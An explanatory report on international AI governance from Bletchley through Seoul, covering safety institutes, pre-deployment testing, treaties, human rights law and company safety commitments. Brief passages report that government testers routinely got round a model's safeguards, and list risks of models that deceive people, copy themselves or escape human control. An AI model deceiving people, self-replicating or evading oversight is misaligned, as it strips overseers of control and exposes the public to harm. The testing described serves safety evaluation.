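# International cooperation on AI that respects international law and human rights: the San Francisco meeting of November 2024 and the summits before it

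## What summits, safety institutes and treaties can each do

Between November 2023 and December 2026 governments tried several ways of cooperating on artificial intelligence. They held summits, set up public bodies to test AI models, endorsed joint declarations, adopted a resolution at the United Nations and opened a treaty for signature. The early summits dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and with the danger that such models might help someone build a weapon or might slip out of human control. Human rights and international law entered the resulting documents unevenly, and the documents differ a great deal in what they oblige anyone to do. The main dates are these:

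- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 21 March 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI.
- 21–22 May 2024: South Korea and the United Kingdom host the second summit, in Seoul.
- 5 September 2024: The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opens its convention on AI for signature.
- 24 October 2024: President Biden issues NSM-25, a memorandum on AI and national security.
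- 20–21 November 2024: The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) first meets, in San Francisco.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- December 2025: The Network drops "safety" from its name.
- February 2026: India hosts the next summit, in New Delhi.
- 15 May 2026: The European Union ratifies the convention, according to the Council of Europe (2026).
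- 5 June 2026: President Trump replaces NSM-25 with a memorandum of his own, NSPM-11.

### Declarations, company promises, directives and treaties

Most summits end in a declaration. Department of Justice Canada's *Definitions* describes a declaration as a generally non-binding text with political or moral force, which states do not sign and ratify. A government that endorses a declaration and then ignores it breaks no law, so nobody can take it to court for that, though other governments may protest and journalists may embarrass it.

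Whether a document is legally binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal duties, not on its title, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. That intention can be hard to establish. Britain and China called their 1984 agreement on Hong Kong a Joint Declaration, but it is a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not intended to be binding, but its provisions later acquired force as customary law, the unwritten law that develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. That history is the best reason to take a weak declaration seriously, though few declarations have gained comparable legal force.

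Companies cannot make treaties, so voluntary promises by AI developers, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, create no duties under international law. If a company breaks such a promise, governments and users usually have no legal claim for the breach itself. National law may still apply in other ways, for instance if the company misled customers or investors about its safety work. A legislature can also write the promise into law.

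A US presidential directive is binding, but only on the president's own officials. As the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) explains, such orders typically instruct the executive branch and stay in force from one administration to the next until a president amends or revokes them. According to the Service's *Executive Orders*, they have the force of law only if they rest on a power that the president holds. People can sue if they think a president has exceeded that power, but they generally cannot use a directive to sue an agency for disobeying it, because presidents add a clause that rules this out. Under Section 7 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), for example, the memorandum creates no right that any party can enforce against the United States. President Trump also used a single sentence of that memorandum to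 rescind an earlier directive, NSM-25, and its associated guidance, without needing a vote in Congress.

A treaty is a written agreement, governed by international law, between states or international organisations that intend to create legal rights and duties. Signing is normally only a first step, and a state is bound once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. By the Council of Europe's count, its convention had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. Yet the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada and Japan as having signed in February 2025 but not ratified. When ratifying, a state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of a particular provision for that state.

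When a state breaks a treaty that binds it, international law requires it to stop and repair the harm, but this duty is hard to enforce. Other parties can complain through diplomats, but they can bring a case before an international court only if the state has accepted that court's jurisdiction. Individuals can complain at the international level only where states have created a procedure for them. In human rights law, this procedure is often in an optional protocol, a separate treaty, so a state can join the main treaty without accepting complaints from individuals.

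### What states owe, and what companies owe

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and protect the rights of people under their jurisdiction. It covers everyone without discrimination, according to RULAC's *International human rights law*, and therefore foreigners as well as citizens. The United Nations divides the duty into three parts. States must respect rights by not interfering with them, protect people against abuse by others (including businesses), and fulfil rights by taking active steps so that people can enjoy them. Every UN member has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and 80 percent have ratified four or more.

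Human rights treaties rely mainly on national law. Governments undertake to bring their own legislation into line with the treaties, and a person whose rights an agency has violated starts in the national system. LSE's *International Human Rights Law* notes that complainants must normally exhaust national remedies before turning to a regional court or UN body, unless those remedies would be ineffective or unreasonably slow.

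International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies only once a conflict exists, apart from a few peacetime duties such as training soldiers in the rules. During a conflict it binds armed groups as well as states. All 196 states have ratified its central treaties, the Geneva Conventions. *Frequently asked questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out the main rules for fighting. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and may not direct attacks at civilians. They may not launch an attack if they expect incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce incidental harm. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must review whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. That duty covers AI-guided weapons,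 even though the Geneva Conventions don't mention AI. The ICRC explains that the UN Charter, not humanitarian law, governs whether a state may go to war.

Companies build nearly all frontier AI, but human rights treaties place their duties on states. The main attempt to address this gap is the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles create no new legal obligations. They restate states' existing duty to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by businesses. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it can breach its own obligations by failing to act. The principles also describe a "responsibility to respect" human rights, which applies to companies everywhere they operate, even where national law requires less. Under the principles, companies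 should carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm their activities may cause, consulting the people affected, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it.

Legal liability remains largely a question of national law. A company that skips due diligence may face criticism, and Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* argues that the principles have become the norm for judging business conduct although they are not binding. But a victim needs a national statute or court to get compensation. The principles' commentary also acknowledges that human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, which is a problem in an industry that sells worldwide from a few countries.

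### An asylum claim scored by software

Suppose a border agency in a country with no law on AI buys an AI system that scores each asylum applicant's credibility from their interview transcript. Caseworkers see the score before they decide. The translation software handles one regional dialect badly, so speakers of that dialect appear to contradict themselves and get lower scores.

Existing law already covers much of this. The 1951 Refugee Convention forbids member states to return refugees to territory where their life or freedom would be threatened on grounds such as race, religion or political opinion, and a refusal based on a faulty score can lead to such a return. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees equality before the law, protects privacy and requires states to provide an effective remedy. A lower average score for one nationality does not prove discrimination,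 because danger differs from one country to another and so country of origin properly matters to an asylum claim. But a court would have good grounds to call a penalty for dialect discriminatory, because dialect has no bearing on whether the person is in danger. Humanitarian law would add protection only if the applicant were in a territory at war.

The agency also cannot shift the blame to its supplier. Under the UN Guiding Principles, states keep their human rights obligations when they hand a service to a business, and they should monitor how the business performs it. The supplier should have tested the system on the dialects that applicants speak. The applicant can appeal, go to the national courts and then, if the state has accepted such complaints, to a regional court or a UN committee.

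The general human rights treaties are weakest on proof. Applicants cannot contest a score they never learn about, and the treaties contain no detailed rule requiring an agency to disclose the score, test the software on each dialect or keep records of its errors. A rule written for AI would be most useful in filling this gap, and would help more than another statement that people have rights.

### AI safety institutes

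The governments at the summits put much of their effort into AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists their three tasks as research, testing models before release, and guidance for industry and government. One public body rarely does all three. Governments wanted the combination because they lacked the expertise to judge frontier models themselves, and the companies that had it also had a financial interest in the results. Britain and the United States announced their institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, TIME reported, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024.

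CSIS compares the institutes to the US highway safety agency, whose crash tests and star ratings gave carmakers a commercial reason to build safer cars. The comparison is a little generous, because the highway agency can also order recalls, whereas most safety institutes have no power to regulate, and they test the models that companies agree to show them. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which also has tasks under the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, told CSIS that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with the institute on tests. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to establish the institute in statute, which it had not yet done.

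An institute of this kind would probably never examine the asylum software. CSIS, following the US institute, uses "AI safety" only for systems at or beyond the state of the art, and a far simpler model can produce a credibility score. CSIS also notes disagreement over whether the term covers bias and ethics.

### The OECD Principles and the Hiroshima code

The summits drew on two earlier texts. Readers can check both, and then every later declaration, memorandum and treaty, for references to human rights and to international law. Such a reference does not make a text binding, but critics and courts can cite it.

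The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They are part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD revised in 2023 and again in May 2024. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency; security and safety; and accountability. The second asks everyone who develops or operates AI to respect human rights throughout a system's life, including non-discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The third would directly help the asylum applicant, because it calls for giving people the information they need to challenge an output that harms them. The Recommendation refers to international law only briefly. Its preamble cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a passage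 on disinformation, added in 2024, mentions "applicable international law".

An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet, but it has no legal force. Even so, OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counted 47 jurisdictions supporting the Principles after the 2024 update. The OECD also reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system. In short, it defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

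The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit. G7 leaders welcomed it in a statement reproduced in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2023). The code builds on the OECD Principles but applies to developers of the most advanced models. The G7 asks them to take eleven actions, including testing models before and after release, reporting publicly on capabilities and limits, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and labelling AI-generated content where feasible. The risks listed in the code include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, discrimination, and threats to human rights. The G7 also asks developers to publish details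 of their evaluations for all of these risks.

The code is voluntary, and the G7 promised only to develop ways of monitoring it. CSIS points out that the code also calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without technical definitions of either word, a gap CSIS hoped the safety institutes would fill. The code is more explicit than the OECD text on human rights and international law, but it adds no binding duties. Under the code, states "must abide by their obligations under international human rights law", which they already had to do, and companies "should" act in line with frameworks such as the UN Guiding Principles, which are also non-binding.

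## The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, convened the first AI Safety Summit to agree next steps on models that governments did not yet understand well. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), he argued in a speech on 26 October that better chips and more computing power were advancing AI at unprecedented speed, and that countries had to deal with the risks if they wanted the benefits. Participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year and thought they had little time to act. Britain also had a national motive, as officials presented its new testing body in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* as a way of deepening the country's "stake and influence" in the technology.

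Sunak had been seeking the companies' cooperation for months. In June 2023 he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear what they would share. On 27 October seven developers, including those three, published their safety policies.

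About 150 people attended, from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They included US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. China's presence could have caused Sunak trouble at home, but Gill judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that he had survived the controversy, helped by Musk, who called Chinese involvement "essential". Many participants accepted the argument for involving China, which was that countries facing a shared danger have to work with governments whose views and interests differ from their own.

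### The Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on 1 November to the text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The United States and China both endorsed it, as did India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024.

The Declaration defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The definition also covers specialised systems with harmful capabilities at that level. It lists no models and sets no threshold of computing power, which keeps it current as the technology advances but leaves each government and company to decide which models qualify.

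The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models. They worried that people might misuse a model on purpose, or that developers might lose control of one whose behaviour did not match human intentions. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They thought part of the problem was that nobody fully understood these models' capabilities, which made them hard to predict.

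The countries planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own risk-based policies, working with others "as appropriate". These policies might include tests, ways of measuring risk, more openness from companies and more expertise inside government. The countries also agreed that frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

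The Bletchley Declaration did not require any country to pass or change a law, so a government could do nothing afterwards and still claim to have kept to the text. The United States and China probably would not have endorsed the same warning otherwise, and this was a reasonable compromise for a first meeting.

### Human rights and law in the wording

The Declaration mentions human rights three times, all in its first three paragraphs. The countries welcome earlier international efforts "to protect human rights and fundamental freedoms". They hope that AI in public services will help people enjoy their human rights. They also recognise that the protection of human rights "needs to be addressed", along with transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and the reduction of bias.

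The declaration does not mention human rights again after it introduces frontier AI in its fourth paragraph. Neither part of its agenda includes them, so a country could carry out the whole agenda without considering how a model affects anyone's rights.

The Bletchley Declaration never mentions international law. The closest phrase is "applicable legal frameworks", which appears twice, both times next to "national circumstances". The declaration uses it to explain why countries may classify risks or make policy differently, not to limit what governments may do with AI.

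The Bletchley Declaration does not refer to international human rights law, although the G7's Hiroshima code, issued two days earlier, does. The larger and more varied membership at Bletchley may explain the difference.

This text recognizes, to a small extent, the risks facing the asylum applicant in the earlier example. The signatories noted significant risks in areas of daily life, including justice, and said that addressing them was urgent. But they did not decide who should do so or by when, and their agenda covers only frontier AI.

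### The safety-testing statement

A smaller group met on 2 November to discuss tests of new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had endorsed the Declaration the day before, but neither it nor any Chinese company is listed. The statement gives no reason, but tests for national security risks produce sensitive results, and the governments proposed to work with others that had "aligned interests". China was also absent from the San Francisco meeting a year later.

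The participants agreed that frontier models should be rigorously assessed before and after release. Developers would run their own tests. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders also tested models "developed within their countries", above all for dangers to national security and public safety and for significant harm to society. They planned to invest in their own expertise, work towards common methods and, when it was safe, share results with countries where companies would deploy the models.

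The commitments are soft even for a summit document, with governments saying they "will plan to" collaborate. The statement contains no promise by a company to hand over a model, no minimum testing period and no rule about what happens if a model does badly. It does not mention human rights or international law.

Britain's own account of the same day, the Chair's Summary, was stronger. In it, officials wrote that countries and companies had agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, and they welcomed company commitments to let the new British institute do such tests. But this was the host's summary, and the companies had put their names to the vaguer statement. When journalists later asked whether companies had broken their word, the answer depended partly on which document they held the companies to.

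Several participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others proposed that governments should, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or should start testing models during training. The summit adopted none of these proposals, and the Chair's Summary deferred them to later summits, which South Korea and France had agreed to host.

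### What access the institutes obtained

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, inside its science and technology ministry, and gave it the first task of preparing tests in time for the models due in 2024. The United States set up its own institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. (The two are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

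In its first months, the British institute struggled to get access to models before their release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported in spring 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given it such access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute time to test it first. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg of Meta told Politico that companies could not go through a separate process in every country. This was a reasonable objection, and one of the better arguments for having the institutes work together.

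Formal agreements with AI companies helped governments test models. The US institute announced agreements on research and testing with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. That autumn the US and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave the company their findings before it released the model on 22 October. They published the results on 19 November, the day before the San Francisco meeting began.

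The institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against harmful requests. In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, meaning that it used software tools to carry out a task step by step. For comparison, the testers put an older version of Sonnet and two OpenAI models through similar tasks. The main scores in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* were these:

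| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity challenges | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving other AI models (100% = best human result) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

The US institute tested the model on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did significantly worse than human experts on most types of question, but with specialised software it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings. Both institutes could routinely get round the version of the safeguards they tested, a weakness researchers had already found in other companies' models.

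In these tests, outsiders evaluated a model before its release, as the participants at Bletchley had called for. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against treating the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. The testers had limited time and spent far less on running the model than it would cost to pay a person for the same tasks, so they may have underestimated what it could do. Anthropic also did not need anyone's approval to release the model.

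A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* again describes it as pre-deployment. But access remained uneven. TIME reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind, the company with the best early record, had not given the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro before deploying it. The public usually can't check such reports. In January 2026 a member of the British parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited commercial and security sensitivities and declined to give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

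Testers' access to models grew in the United States. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, emphasizes national security and the state of international competition in AI.

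Then in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British until US agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration also wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models.

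On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) took this as a sign of a softer line on international safety work. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days. They rate the institute highly and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models came out, but they conclude that it can no longer take early access for granted and that only legislation could give it a right to see the models.

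The US request did not clearly go against anything agreed at Bletchley. Under the safety-testing statement, each government is responsible for models developed in its own country and shares its test results where it safely can. The statement does not entitle other governments to the models themselves. This was always its weakness for Britain, which depends on American companies for most of the models it tests.

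### The International AI Safety Report

The summit's other lasting product is a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, which Britain proposed and all the countries present welcomed. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the group writing it. Participating countries would nominate members of an advisory panel.

Bengio's group published an interim edition in May 2024, in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates followed in late 2025, and the second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of the New Delhi summit. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that more than 100 experts contributed to it and that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but that the experts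 had full control of the content. Governments could comment but could not remove findings.

The main conclusion of the 2026 edition is that capabilities had advanced rapidly over the previous year and safety practices had not kept up, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. This is uncomfortable for the governments that commissioned the series. The experts make no specific policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. This probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to keep backing the work, but it also allows a government to welcome each edition without acting on it.

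Of everything the summit produced, the report best fulfils the first half of the Bletchley agenda, the shared science. Its scope is limited, though. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes the 2026 edition as more narrowly focused on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems.

### The civil society letter and the organisers' reply

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Human rights organisations were among the signatories. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group, which works on digital rights, and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. Connected by Data announced the letter in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

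In the full text, which the TUC published, they objected first to the guest list, writing that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while the corporations that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems. They also thought the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks when algorithms were already getting people fired and lenders were profiling applicants by identity or postcode. Their other examples were biometric surveillance and predictive policing, in which police use software to forecast crime. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were using automated decisions that exposed people to error and bias on a large scale.

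Sunak had partly anticipated the complaint about subject matter. In his speech of 26 October he said that work on frontier AI should go alongside action on immediate harms. According to the Chair's Summary, participants also noted that dealing with one kind of risk did not exclude dealing with the other, and they wanted current harms such as discrimination and election disinformation tackled with equal urgency. In response to the complaint about attendance, the organisers could point to the civil society leaders at the summit and to discussions held beforehand. The government told the UK Parliament that it had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain.

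The text of the Declaration partly supports the organisers. It covers employment, justice and other parts of daily life, and the signatories called bias, privacy and human rights "critically important". It does not contain the words "existential" or "extinction". Some people who fear those outcomes thought it too mild. One commenter in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the wording a B+ and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are also not speculative in the way the letter implied, since the institutes could measure some of the relevant skills within a year.

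The letter was more accurate about what governments undertook to do. Governments can work on frontier risk and present harms at once, as the organisers said, but the agenda covers only frontier risk, and the summit set up no comparable programme of work on present harms. Britain did intend its institute to look at social harms, including bias, but bias was not one of the four areas in the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

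The complaint about influence also has some support. The safety-testing statement lists ten companies alongside the governments but no union or rights group, although civil society representatives took part in discussions that day. The Chair's Summary names four hosts of earlier discussions: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and TechUK, an industry association. Other groups could take part in the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the summit, but the governments negotiated elsewhere. Including the companies made sense because they owned the models that the institutes wanted to test, but that did not require excluding the unions.

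The organisers' best defence is that other bodies were already working on rights. In the Chair's Summary, Britain and other countries welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on a treaty covering AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A summit on frontier models did not have to duplicate that work, but the Declaration could have mentioned the treaty negotiations or its signatories' existing human rights obligations, and it mentioned neither.

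## The Seoul summit of May 2024

At the second summit, ministers referred to international human rights law, which the Bletchley Declaration had left out, but they did so in a paragraph about chemical and biological weapons. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Rishi Sunak chaired a video session for leaders on 21 May 2024, and the two host countries' technology ministers chaired a larger session the next day. The summit produced four texts, none of them legally binding. Three different groups endorsed them, so who made a promise depends on which text it appears in.

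| Text | Who backed it | Human rights | International law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | Yes, with the rule of law | No |
| Statement of Intent on AI safety science | The same leaders | No | No |
| Ministerial Statement | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes, in one sentence |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | No | Only "relevant international agreements" |

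### What the leaders and ministers agreed

The same ten countries that had joined the safety-testing statement at Bletchley adopted the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), so China was again absent. Their leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as equal goals. They called for more cooperation on AI in order, among other things, "to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". At Bletchley, countries had said only that the protection of human rights needed to be addressed. The Seoul Declaration makes human rights a purpose of cooperation, but it sets no limit on what a government may do with AI. The leaders also named the Council of Europe among the bodies they wanted to work with, and welcomed the resolution on AI that the UN General Assembly had adopted two months earlier.

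The leaders annexed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which deals with the new safety institutes. It lists steps including sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and building tests together, but qualifies nearly all of them with "may" or "as appropriate". The leaders also expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network, which became the Network that met in San Francisco that November. The Statement of Intent mentions neither human rights nor international law. As a result, the institutes began their joint work without any instruction to consider rights, though the omission might be excusable in a technical document.

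The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) had much wider backing, including from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China and Brazil, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign it. China attended in person and took part in the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which does not explain why China did not sign.

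The ministers covered more issues than the leaders had. They encouraged everyone who develops or deploys AI to "assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts". This is close to the human rights due diligence in the UN Guiding Principles, though the ministers did not cite them. It would also fit the asylum software better than anything agreed at Bletchley. But the ministers only encouraged it, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* observed that the statement as a whole lacked specifics.

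### Paragraph 1.3 and the weapons treaties

In paragraph 1.3 the ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They then affirmed the "continuing importance" of acting consistently with relevant international law. They cited as examples the two treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and, last, international human rights law.

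States already had substantial duties under four sources of international law. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons or to help anyone else do so, and requires them to make the same conduct a crime in national law. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons and requires its members to prevent anyone from developing or producing them on their territory. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every member of the United Nations, including those outside the two conventions. It requires states to pass and enforce laws that stop non-state actors from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials and technology used to make them. Human rights law also requires states to protect people's lives from threats by others.

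The paragraph therefore adds nothing to states' legal obligations. The ministers limited their affirmation to what was "in accordance with each state's obligations", and those obligations differ. Israel, for example, backed the statement although it had never ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and had not joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

The paragraph makes it easier to apply the existing rules to AI. The two conventions and the resolution do not mention AI, so a government might have argued that its duty of prevention covers laboratories and chemicals but not software. That argument is harder to make for a government that has agreed, in the same paragraph that mentions the treaties, that a model can help a terrorist build a weapon. No court could enforce the paragraph, but a diplomat can quote it to the governments that agreed to it.

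The paragraph does much less for human rights. Human rights law comes last in a list about weapons, and the ministers did not say what it requires of a model's developer or of the state where the developer is based. The British government's press summary of the sentence kept the two weapons conventions but dropped Resolution 1540 and human rights law. The next paragraph, on models that deceive people or copy themselves without permission, cites no law, and there was no treaty on loss of control to cite.

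### How a risk threshold works

The ministers and the companies both made promises about risk thresholds. A threshold is the point at which a model's risks become intolerable unless safeguards reduce them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the method as it has developed in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Applied to biological weapons, it might run like this:

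1. The developer names a harm, for instance that someone without scientific training uses the model to make a dangerous pathogen.
2. It decides how much of that risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a number of deaths.
3. It picks something measurable to stand in for the risk, such as how much better novices plan laboratory work with the model than with a search engine.
4. It fixes the result at which extra safeguards become necessary, with a margin in case the tests underestimate the model.
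5. It fixes how well those safeguards must work, for instance how many expert attempts to get round them must fail.
6. It tests the model and the safeguards. If the model has crossed the line and the safeguards fall short, development or release stops.

Most of this is engineering, but the second step requires judging how much danger other people should bear. The best argument for governments to set thresholds themselves is that a company that profits from releasing a model is badly placed to make that judgement alone. Common thresholds would also let outsiders compare companies.

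The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify such thresholds and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. As at Bletchley, the host's account was firmer than the text. In its press release, the British government described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and Computer Weekly reported in its headline that they were setting red lines.

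The 27 governments do not appear to have published any joint proposal on thresholds before the Paris summit opened in February 2025. This did not clearly break their word, since private talks about a draft would have satisfied an "ambition". But the companies kept writing their own vague thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve of the company frameworks they examined below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

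### What the companies promised

On the first day of the summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Zhipu is Chinese, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

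Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the time of the Paris summit. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered items:

- **I.** Assess the risks of frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- **II.** Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how the company chose them, and check whether a model has crossed them or is getting close. The thresholds should align with international agreements that bind the company's home government.
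- **III.** Explain how the company will find and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights.
- **IV.** Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold. If safeguards cannot bring the risk back below it, do not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **V.** Keep investing in the ability to do all this.
- **VI.** Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company.
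- **VII.** Tell the public how the work is going, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
- **VIII.** Explain "how, if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

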